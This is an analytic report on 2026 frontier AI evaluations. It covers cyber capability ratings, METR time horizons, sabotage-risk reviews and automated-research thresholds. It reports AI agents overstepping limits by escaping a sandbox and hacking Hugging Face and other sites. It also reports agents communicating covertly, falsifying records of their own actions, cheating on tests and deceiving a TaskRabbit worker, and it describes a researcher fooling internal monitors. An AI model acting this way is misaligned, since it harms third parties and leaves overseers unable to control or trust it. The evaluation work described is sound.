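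Kendall's letter gave the doubling time as four months, not 4.7. The shorter figure may be rounded, or it may include Mythos Preview. AISI found a similar shift in METR's results for software tasks, where adding Mythos Preview shortened the doubling time from 4.2 to 4 months.

The February estimate did not depend on any one model. When AISI left out each model in turn, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. It is much harder to say how far the April models exceeded the trend, because the test had become too easy for them. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12 hours. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 completed five of them on every attempt, and the sixth as well once AISI removed the token limit.

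### The case that Mythos was overrated

Some critics thought Anthropic had exaggerated. They pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on many cyber benchmarks and that its release had not caused a disaster.

In June, Epoch AI combined about 15 cyber benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model writes exploits, into a single index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), so a model on that trend would have reached its score around November 2026. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (90% interval: 1 to 5 months). The two intervals overlap, but even the low end for Mythos Preview is ahead of the trend.

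Epoch AI also explained why the two models had looked equal. Some testers had used the early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which really was close to GPT-5.5. Several benchmarks were also near saturation, and the gap became clear only when researchers released harder ones. Anthropic made one of the tests that contributed most to the jump in the index, but others came from AISI and outside researchers.

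The flyingpenguin blog post *The Boy That Cried Mythos* objected that Anthropic's Firefox test covered only one component of the browser, with important protections missing, and that Opus 4.6, not Mythos Preview, had found the flaws. Firefox's makers had already fixed the flaws. These are good reasons not to read the test as a successful attack on people's browsers, but they don't explain the gap between the two models' exploit counts, two and 181, because both models worked on the same flaws under the same conditions.

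The critics had a stronger case about the model's ability to find flaws. The security start-up AISLE said that even some small models with public weights could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that it did better than the AI tools he had used before.

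Other organisations had more success. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, compared the model to elite security researchers, though it said the model had found no new kinds of flaw. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above in May. But Project Glasswing offered up to $100 million in free use of the model, and searching much harder would turn up more flaws even with an older model. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was clearly a large advance in writing exploits. It thought the main gains in finding flaws were probably fewer false alarms and better judgment about which flaws mattered.

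AISI's later tests also suggest that smaller or freely available models could not do the same work. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* described the April jumps as among the largest AISI had seen. The best model with public weights, GLM-5.2, matched Opus 4.6 on short tasks but only the older Opus 4.5 on the ranges. On The Last Ones, it kept pace with Opus 4.6 for 11 steps and then stalled. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps, and recognising a flaw that someone else has pointed out is only a small part of that work.

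Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), called models such as Mythos Preview "warning shots" but not yet a national security threat. Clarke's *Top cybersecurity chief warns of AI dangers* quotes his reason, that they were "not finding new attacks", only exposing more weaknesses.

### OpenAI's Critical rating

OpenAI kept its cyber rating at High through GPT-5.6 Sol, its July 2026 model. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in its next model, Astra. It had run the tests over the previous few days and reached its conclusion the night before.

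This flag was precautionary and came before anyone outside OpenAI could use the model. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and said that government agencies and selected safety organisations would test the model.

On 1 September, 25 days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) went further and said that the model met the Critical threshold. OpenAI's first High ratings in biology and cyber attack had been precautionary, but this time it concluded that the model had the capability.

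Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two zero-days during the test. In expert-led assessments, it found unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system that were both hardened with many layers of protection, and built working attacks on both. OpenAI's charts show what Astra could do for approved security professionals, who face fewer restrictions than ordinary users.

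One of the two ways to reach Critical requires zero-days and exploits in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention. OpenAI's strongest examples are of this kind, but they cover one browser and one operating system, which may not count as "many". The company also summarised the requirement as working "without a person guiding each step", which is looser than the framework's wording. Experts led these assessments, so how much they steered the model matters, but OpenAI did not say.

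### Irregular's tests of Astra

Irregular tested Astra in cooperation with OpenAI. Its main test, FrontierCyber, uses current software and hardware, with no planted flaws and no prepared route to the goal. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges (38%), compared with 34 (15%) for GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Success rate | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
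| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench (long attacks) | 27% | 59% |
| Evasion (short tasks) | 51% | 52% |

The levels reflect how difficult Irregular expected the challenges to be. Both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, so these expectations were not very accurate in the middle of the scale. Neither model solved any challenges at the top level, which is consistent with its expected difficulty.

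Some of Astra's largest gains were on the long attacks, where earlier models had been weakest. It succeeded at least once in nine of the ten scenarios. Its score of 59% was clearly higher than those of OpenAI's earlier models and Anthropic's. Epoch AI, which confirmed with Irregular that scores on this test are comparable between companies, lists Mythos Preview at 29% and its successor, Claude Mythos 5, at 37%. OpenAI had rated both GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.6 Sol as High, although GPT-5.3-Codex completed no scenarios and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 27%, so models can improve considerably without a change in OpenAI's rating.

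The ability to avoid detection, however, hardly improved. An attacker who is easy to notice is much less likely to succeed against an organisation with an alert security team.

Astra also found zero-days that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed, including flaws in a widely used database, a browser component and an up-to-date phone. The attack on the browser component would not have been enough to take over an ordinary browser, because Irregular had switched off a layer of protection. Irregular concluded that Astra could pose "meaningful risk to real-world systems" but could not successfully attack fully hardened targets.

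This last finding is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's account, in which Astra broke through a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI and Irregular may have tested the model on different products, or OpenAI's experts may have given it more time or better tools. "Hardened" and "fully hardened" may also mean different things. Irregular's results show a large increase in ability, but they do not independently confirm the part of OpenAI's evidence that the rating depended on most.

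### AISI's Zero Energy range

AISI had said in April that ranges without defences would soon be too easy. It spent five months building a harder one, Zero Energy, with the American security company SpecterOps and help from the NCSC. Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research and divides its network into corporate, management and research areas. Internal traffic is signed or encrypted, administrators use a dedicated workstation, and software monitors the machines for signs of attack.

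The builders did not deliberately include a route to the goal. According to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, the NCSC reviewed the design and found no complete way through it. AISI told the models only that they had to obtain a credential for the main administrator account in the research area. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would succeed.

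AISI published the results on 1 December for the Astra model that OpenAI had rated in September and for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in mid-November.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed | None | 11 of 11 full runs | 12 of 12 |
| Median time | – | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | – | $429 | $168 |

Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an unrelated technical fault stopped a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra early. The "five hours" in many headlines was the length of GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, not its usual time. Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence of reliability on this range, since a model with a 78% chance of success per run would do this only about one time in 20.

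AISI considered the models' methods as important as their score. The models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) says that AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges. The behaviour is also relevant to Horne's view in April that models were not finding new attacks, because the Astra models had to devise new techniques where no weakness had been left for them to exploit.

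### Caveats and the NCSC's reading

AISI misconfigured a router in Zero Energy, which let the models reach protected internal systems from the start without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. The models still had no login details. Like The Last Ones, Zero Energy therefore measured what a model can do once it is partly inside a network, not whether it can get in. AISI plans to correct the error and test one starting position outside the network and one inside.

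Other conditions made the task easier than a real attack. The network had automatic protection but no security team, human or AI, to respond to alarms. One Windows protection was off because it did not work properly in the simulation, and the machines lacked security updates from September onwards. AISI also disabled the safeguards that OpenAI applies to public versions. OpenAI says that, in its own tests of attempts to get round those safeguards, Astra refuses 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Zero Energy measures capability and gives little indication of how much of it a criminal could use.

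The models might have performed better with improved supporting software, a bigger budget or a person steering them. AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The simulated network also lacked the old equipment and employee mistakes found in most real networks, which could have made it harder to attack. However, most organisations now use cloud services to control logins and Zero Energy did not, so success there may not carry over.

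Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, wrote in a post on the same day that it was possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own, given the security practices his agency commonly sees. He noted that the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones. But he thought the results did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation or, as Infosecurity Magazine quotes him, "evade a capable security operations team".

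Haigh advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. He expected models with public weights to reach Astra's level during 2027, based on a gap of four to six months. In a July post, AISI had put the gap at four to seven months and warned that it did not know whether those models would repeat the April jumps.

### How far the outside tests confirm the rating

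No outside test measured the whole of OpenAI's Critical threshold, but each bears on one of the two ways to reach it.

| Ways to reach Critical | Closest outside evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-days and exploits in many hardened, critical systems, without human help | Irregular: zero-days in widely used software and a phone | No success against fully hardened targets |
| New kinds of attack on hardened targets, carried out from start to finish from a broad goal alone | AISI: Zero Energy completed in every full run | The models began partly inside a simulated network with no defenders |

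Either way is enough to meet the threshold, and the second has stronger outside support. AISI gave the models only an objective, on a network with serious protections, and they devised and carried out an original approach. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* describes this behaviour as supporting OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet the threshold. The evidence falls short mainly on the phrase "from start to finish", because AISI's mistake removed the first stage of the attack. It is also debatable whether the network counts as a hardened target, because one protection was off and nobody was watching.

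The outside results make it hard to argue that OpenAI rated Astra far too high. They would have justified a precautionary flag on their own, but they are not quite enough to confirm the capability, which still depends on OpenAI's own work on the browser and the operating system. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure on Zero Energy also supports OpenAI's decision to draw the line between that model and Astra. AISI has not yet published results on the range for other companies' models, so outsiders cannot tell whether an Anthropic model would also have passed.

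OpenAI published its rating on 1 September and the AI Security Institute (AISI) published its results on 1 December, a lag of −91 days. Measured from the "cannot rule out" statement of 7 August, the lag is −116 days. AISI had published one earlier evaluation of Astra, on 28 September, but it covered the model's tendency to take unauthorised actions rather than the limits of its ability.

Only some of AISI's test dates are public. It tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, about three weeks before it reported, according to Diario TI. It has given no dates for GPT-6 Astra, the model that OpenAI rated. AISI says that a model beat the range the first time it was used. If that first use was the November test, AISI ran GPT-6 Astra on the range at least 70 days after OpenAI's rating. If AISI tested GPT-6 Astra first, the gap between the rating and the test could be much shorter.

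The 91 days also include time AISI needed to build a suitable test. Its older ranges had no real defences, so even a perfect score on them could not have shown that a model could attack a hardened target. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and ran the first test no later than 13 November, so it had started by about mid-June, nearly two months before OpenAI first warned that Astra might be Critical.

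## Autonomous action without human control

The Astra models attacked a simulated network because testers told them to. A model could also act against the wishes of the people running it, by working for long periods without their consent, acquiring money or computing power, or copying itself to machines they do not control. Evaluators of this risk have to judge both whether a model is able to do these things and whether something in its training or situation would lead it to try. Tests for biological weapons can mostly ignore a model's inclinations, because a human attacker would provide the intent.

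Whether a model escapes its operators' control is a separate question from whether it speeds up AI research, since it could do either without the other. Even a perfectly obedient model could double the pace of its developer's research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR found in November 2026 that something close to this had happened at Anthropic.

Developers have mostly made statements about the risk of autonomous action rather than flagging models for it. OpenAI has no High level for long-range autonomy or autonomous replication. Anthropic publishes estimates of what it calls sabotage risk, the risk that a model's own misaligned actions contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. A model is misaligned, roughly, if it pursues aims its developer did not intend.

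### From GPT-4 to GPT-5

ARC Evals, which later became METR, tested early versions of GPT-4 before OpenAI released it in March 2023. ARC Evals connected the model to a program that let the model run commands, reason step by step and delegate work to copies of itself. The group wanted to know whether this system, starting with a little money and a rented server, could earn more money, set up more copies of itself and make itself harder to shut down.

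GPT-4 was ineffective at the task as a whole, though it managed some of the smaller steps. In the best-known episode, with help from a researcher, it persuaded a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep out software) by claiming to have poor eyesight.

OpenAI reported this finding in its GPT-4 system card and called it preliminary. ARC Evals had not trained the model for the task and never had the final version. ARC Evals published its account on 17 March, three days after GPT-4's release, according to METR's *Featured Research*. Both publications describe the same experiment, so one does not independently confirm the other.

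METR tested GPT-5 before its release in August 2025 and concluded that it was unlikely to pose a catastrophic risk by replicating itself and evading shutdown, or by sabotaging AI development. The model could complete software tasks that take a skilled person about two hours, which METR considered far too little for either.

This conclusion would have been unreliable if GPT-5 had deliberately done badly on the tests. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how METR had an AI system review the model's written reasoning to check for this. The review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose, though it also found many cases of cheating. OpenAI answered a checklist of questions about facts that METR could not verify from outside, which METR said made it more confident in its results.

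OpenAI judged GPT-5 to be below High for AI self-improvement, the area it tracks that is closest to autonomous action. The developer and the evaluator therefore agreed in both 2023 and 2025 that each year's model was not yet dangerous in this way. The model's plain failure was enough to support that view in 2023, but in 2025 METR also had to assume that the model's reasoning was a fair guide to its behaviour and that OpenAI's answers were accurate.

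### Self-replication in controlled settings

UK AISI's RepliBench, published in April 2025, separately tests the parts of self-replication: obtaining resources, extracting a model's weights from the system that holds them, copying the weights to new machines, and keeping the copies running. The best models could already rent servers from cloud providers, but they had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would last.

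In its December 2025 trends report, the institute said that models' success rates on its self-replication tests had risen from under 5% to over 60% in two years. It stressed that the tests used controlled, simplified settings, and thought models were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions.

The two statements are compatible. A model with a 60% chance of completing each of the four parts, and no retries, would complete all four about 13% of the time (0.6⁴). A real attempt would also have to get past the security around a leading developer's weights, and people might notice and stop it. Still, the rise is large enough that failure at the individual steps, which decided the question for GPT-4, no longer provides much reassurance.

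### How METR computes a time horizon

The tasks METR uses to measure time horizons come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check the answers. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation.

METR first pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks. For most tasks, it takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs two hours and another needs eight, the task counts as four hours long (√(2 × 8)). For some tasks it has no reliable timings and uses estimates. A model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates its chance of success to the length of the task:

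ln(p / (1 − p)) = β × log₂(h / t)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *p* is the model's chance of success, and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is *h*, because when *t* equals *h* the right-hand side is zero and *p* is one half. For a model with a horizon of 16 hours and a β of 0.69, the formula predicts success on 80% of attempts at a four-hour task, 50% at a 16-hour task and 20% at a 64-hour task.

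A 16-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long a model can work unattended. Models usually finish a task several times faster than people do. A model with this horizon may still fail at two days of office work. The people METR times are new to each task, as a freelancer would be, and an employee who knew the project might need much less time. METR has also found that models do worse on messy tasks and when people, rather than automatic checks, judge the result.

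Success also varies widely between tasks of similar length. METR gave GPT-5 a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Why METR stopped giving firm values

To measure a model's horizon, METR needs both tasks the model usually completes and tasks it usually fails. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). METR enlarged the set in January, but newer models soon completed some of the hardest tasks in the larger set too.

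METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, twice that of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. The confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026) argued in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that with an interval that wide, nobody could tell whether progress had sped up or the measurement had become unreliable. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that its tasks could not give reliable values above 16 hours.

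| Model | Released | METR's 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | About 3 hours on the enlarged set of tasks |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours (interval 5 to 66) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 11.3, 71 or over 270 hours |

The three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol come from different ways of scoring attempts in which the model cheated. The highest figure, which counts these attempts as successes, is about 24 times as long as the lowest, which counts them as failures. Neither method is satisfactory, because cheating on a task doesn't show whether the model could have done it honestly.

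METR wrote in its 2025 progress report that models which cheated in its tests were aware that users did not want them to. The cheating spoils measurements of what a model can do, but it is therefore also evidence about control, because it is a mild form of the behaviour that evaluators fear.

A statistical problem affects the older part of the record. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. He found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI systems, while difficulty rises roughly as METR assumes for shorter and longer tasks. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

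Most of the rise from GPT-4 to o1 falls in that easy stretch, so METR's chart probably overstates how much models improved in those 21 months. The criticism does not apply to the rise from 40 minutes to 12 hours over the next 14 months.

### The update of November 2026

On 20 November, METR published an update with much longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, tested models that were already public. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites The Information and reports that the length of task the best models can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year, and that GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. With the longer tasks, METR can say more about models above the old ceiling, but it estimated how long people would need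 for the added tasks, so the top of the new scale is less certain than the bottom.

The update also included open-ended work, where models did much worse. METR asked them to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A model operating without its developer's consent would need this kind of judgment, because nobody would give it a well-defined task or tell it when it had succeeded.

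In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that the chart greatly overstates what models can do in practice. Using figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI, he estimates that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Horizons projected from benchmark scores were 33 and 41 times as long.

Part of the gap comes from how task length is measured, since the companies' researchers know their projects and METR's contractors do not. Naam estimates that this accounts for up to a tenfold difference, which would still leave a gap of three or four times. He also infers the newest models' horizons from a general capability index, not from METR's direct measurements. His argument is a good reason not to read a week-long horizon as a week of independent real-world work. It is less reassuring about unauthorised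 action, because a group of agents (AI models that carry out tasks with tools) can fail repeatedly and still do damage if one attempt works, whereas an employer needs a model to succeed most of the time.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's sabotage reports

In 2025, METR began reviewing developers' arguments about misaligned models as well as testing the models. Anthropic gave METR its unredacted report and internal documents, and let it interview staff, for the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, published on 28 October. Anthropic had argued that the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 was very low but not negligible. It considered nine routes to disaster, including a model that copies itself out of the company and operates alone, and one that keeps running inside the company without permission.

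Anthropic gave three general reasons for its conclusion:

- Opus 4 was unreliable on complex tasks that required more than tens of minutes of independent work.
- It could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on such tasks.
- It was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same from one conversation to the next.

METR agreed that each of the nine routes added little risk. It accepted the point about reliability and mostly accepted the other two. It thought Opus 4 might manage hour-long software tasks reliably with very expensive supporting software, but that even this would be far below the ability needed for serious sabotage.

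METR's main disagreement was about what Anthropic's tests could detect. The tests relied heavily on the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. METR thought that Opus 4 could in theory be doing a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning without writing it down, and that the tests would not make this obvious. It thought this was unlikely, partly because of its experience with earlier models and partly because Opus 4 was not very capable.

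The review also changed the report, so the final agreement is partly the result of METR's criticism. An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version listed three significant issues and nine minor ones, after Anthropic had dealt with several of the problems.

METR's next review, in March 2026, covered Claude Opus 4.6. METR again agreed with Anthropic that the risk that the model's misaligned actions would contribute substantially to a catastrophe was "very low but not negligible". But it had more doubts about Anthropic's reasoning than before, and thought several of the supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments.

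The main dispute was over how well the alignment assessment, a set of tests, could detect unwanted aims in a model. A model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested, and METR thought this might have weakened the results. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, which suggested that it might have missed more. METR said it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident.

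By then, the argument that models were too weak to be dangerous was much less convincing. Anthropic had described Opus 4 as unreliable beyond tens of minutes, while METR's very uncertain estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours. The case for low risk depended more on the model's good behaviour, the part of the evidence METR trusted least.

Later work supports METR's concern. In a November 2026 study included in METR's *Notes*, Girit, Hariharan and Shor had AI agents investigate 19 tests of alignment and 36 tests of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looked fake or the task looked like a trap. Models must be able to recognise a test before they can behave differently because of it, but the study does not show that they do behave differently.

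### Company-wide risk and Anthropic's change of level

A review of one model at its release does not cover what the developer's other agents are doing inside the company. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) set out a plan to assess each company as a whole. METR published the first such assessment in May 2026, after examining the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

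METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", which it defined as a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It judged that the agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. It expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

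METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) reported that agents could finish software projects that would take experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check, but were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent. It also reported that on hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority to finish or to appear to have finished. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had taken extreme actions to gain lasting power.

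Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment to "low" in its August 2026 risk report. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company's arguments still pointed to "very low", but it chose the higher level because it had become less certain. Anthropic's report covered more capable models than its earlier reports, including one that the company used only internally.

METR had published its doubts about the alignment tests five months earlier, and by August Anthropic was making a similar allowance for what its evidence might have missed. METR had still agreed with the "very low" level in March, and the March and August judgments concern different models. thezvi agreed with the new level but found several of the arguments weak, and was not convinced that Anthropic could reliably stop a future model from copying itself out.

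### The incidents of 2026

In late July, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken out of an isolated environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. The models had also used exposed credentials to enter accounts on four other services, though OpenAI found no evidence of wider effects there. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, then spent six days at OpenAI examining what the models had done.

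MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* reports findings published on 26 August. More than 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the system that scored their work operated. METR also found that agents had falsified records of their own actions, on a small scale, in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

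Over the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta reported breaches by their own agents, and Reuters found that OpenAI's agents had used more than ten outside websites for unauthorised communication, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face hack by rogue AI agents*. Anthropic's models had unintended internet access during tests and hacked three real websites. thezvi notes that the company discovered this only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review old test runs.

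Coordination on this scale was the most important behavior that neither developers nor outside evaluators had reported from their tests. METR's time horizon measures one agent's performance on one task, and the sabotage reports mainly cover what a single model might do. In July, agents pooled their discoveries and ran experiments for one another, and METR thought they had achieved things they probably could not have achieved alone. An accurate estimate of one agent's ability can therefore understate what hundreds of agents can do together.

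The agents' apparent motive was less surprising. METR had found in May that agents exceed their authority to complete hard tasks, and the July attack was an extreme case of this, with real victims. The attack fits less well with Anthropic's approach to risk assessment, which focuses on models that intend serious harm. As thezvi points out, most of the damage at OpenAI was incidental to what the agents were trying to do.

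The incidents also weaken evidence that METR used in March, when it counted weeks of use without a major incident in favour of Opus 4.6. Anthropic found its breaches only when it searched for them, so a period without known incidents may mean only that nobody has looked. When METR said in May that agents could not hide a large rogue deployment, it meant from a company that was actively investigating. In September, Senator Josh Hawley accused OpenAI of letting its tests continue after it knew that agents were misbehaving. METR's review could not settle this, because it did not establish when OpenAI found out. It covered mainly 7 to 13 July, although agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May.

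METR's president, Chris Painter, told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September that agents now do so much work so quickly that people often cannot supervise them in detail, and that companies use AI systems to monitor other AI systems. He asked companies and the government to publish more about incidents and about how well safeguards work (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*).

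None of these accounts describes a model copying its own weights to outside machines and keeping itself running there, which is the ability ARC Evals looked for in 2023. The agents at OpenAI acted without permission for days, but they ran on computing power that OpenAI was paying for and could switch off.

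## Automated AI research and the dispute over Anthropic's threshold

In November 2026, after eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data, METR questioned the company's August judgment that the pace of AI progress had not yet doubled. METR published a review of that judgment and a separate assessment of Anthropic's progress in October. This is the clearest disagreement between a developer and an outside evaluator, because both judged the same private figures against the same written threshold.

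Automated AI research poses a less direct danger than a biological weapon or a cyber attack. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, an edited podcast episode from the group 80,000 Hours, Rodriguez describes the danger as a loop. If AI does a large share of a developer's coding and experiments, the next model arrives sooner. That model does even more of the work, so the one after it arrives sooner still, and each round leaves people less time to check that a model is safe before they use it to build its successor. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, or RSI. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, an article in The Indian Express, defines RSI more strictly, as an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with no human involvement. Anthropic's threshold, which METR calls an early warning threshold, comes before that point.

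### From replacing a researcher to doubling the pace

Anthropic's 2025 policy had two levels for AI research. A model reached the lower one if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. It reached the higher one if it could dramatically accelerate "effective scaling", the combined growth in computing power and in how efficiently developers use it.

After the 2026 rewrite, Anthropic's February risk report considered whether a model could automate research in any domain, not only in AI. The company then changed the AI research threshold again. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the update among the changes to its policy since the previous report. The test is now whether models could replace all of the company's research staff or whether the rate of AI progress has doubled.

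These changes make it harder for outsiders to judge whether a company has reached the threshold. An outside evaluator could test whether a model does a junior researcher's job by giving it a junior researcher's tasks. But a doubling in the rate of progress happens across a company over many months, and nobody can detect it by testing one model. An evaluator needs the company's records, including scores for models it has not released.

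According to Rodriguez, Anthropic plans to make its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its own AI development by the time it reaches the threshold. METR's *June 2026 Progress Report* (2026) describes a test of that monitoring, in which a METR researcher working inside Anthropic played a misbehaving AI model and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. Monitors that could also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the attempt almost immediately, so METR thought it would be very hard for current models to do the same.

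### The February case and METR's review in May

In February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any domain. METR reviewed the argument and concluded in May that the evidence did not adequately support it.

Part of that evidence was a survey about how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR thought the results revealed little about the overall risk, because the sample was small and the questions were poorly framed and offered only coarse answers. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

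A small survey can easily miss a minority view. Suppose a company asks 15 randomly chosen employees whether a model could do a researcher's job, and all of them say no. As many as 18% of all employees might still disagree, because a sample of 15 would then include none of them about 5% of the time (0.82¹⁵). If one of the 15 left the answer blank, counting it as a "no" would change 7% of the answers.

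METR also found that Anthropic's argument had not considered that AI could speed up research substantially before it could fully automate it. A model that cannot replace any single researcher might still let each of them try many more ideas. The speed-up METR later found at Anthropic was mainly of this kind, since staff said it came from AI assistance, not from AI working by itself.

METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on evidence that appeared after the release of Opus 4.6. With only the evidence in the report, it would probably have disagreed. METR's own evaluations indicated that the model could not do research by itself in key domains, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated research in any of them. The lack of such reports is reasonable evidence against full automation, which users would probably have noticed, but poor evidence against a partial speed-up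 inside a developer, which outsiders could not have seen.

METR published two versions of its review, one covering the risk report as METR first received it and the other covering the changes Anthropic planned to make. The updated version, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, no longer contains the complaint about how Anthropic presented its survey results, because Anthropic had addressed that error. The main weaknesses in Anthropic's argument remained, and METR still did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion.

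METR recommended larger surveys with more detailed answer options. It also asked for evidence that could serve as a leading indicator, a measure that changes before the pace of progress does. Anthropic did cite leading indicators in its August report.

### The jump in April

Between its February report and METR's review, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which scored far above the previous trend on the company's own index of progress. The index, AECI, is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks on a single scale. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives the size of the jump in its title and quotes Anthropic's explanation that the gains the company could identify were "confidently attributable to human research, not AI assistance".

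Outsiders considered several other explanations. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, noted that Mythos cost about five times as much as earlier models, which suggested it was about five times as large. A much larger model brings forward gains that would otherwise have come later, but a company cannot keep increasing size at that rate. Todd also considered whether AI had made Anthropic's researchers productive enough to make progress three times as fast. He thought this less plausible than a temporary gain from size but could not rule it out.

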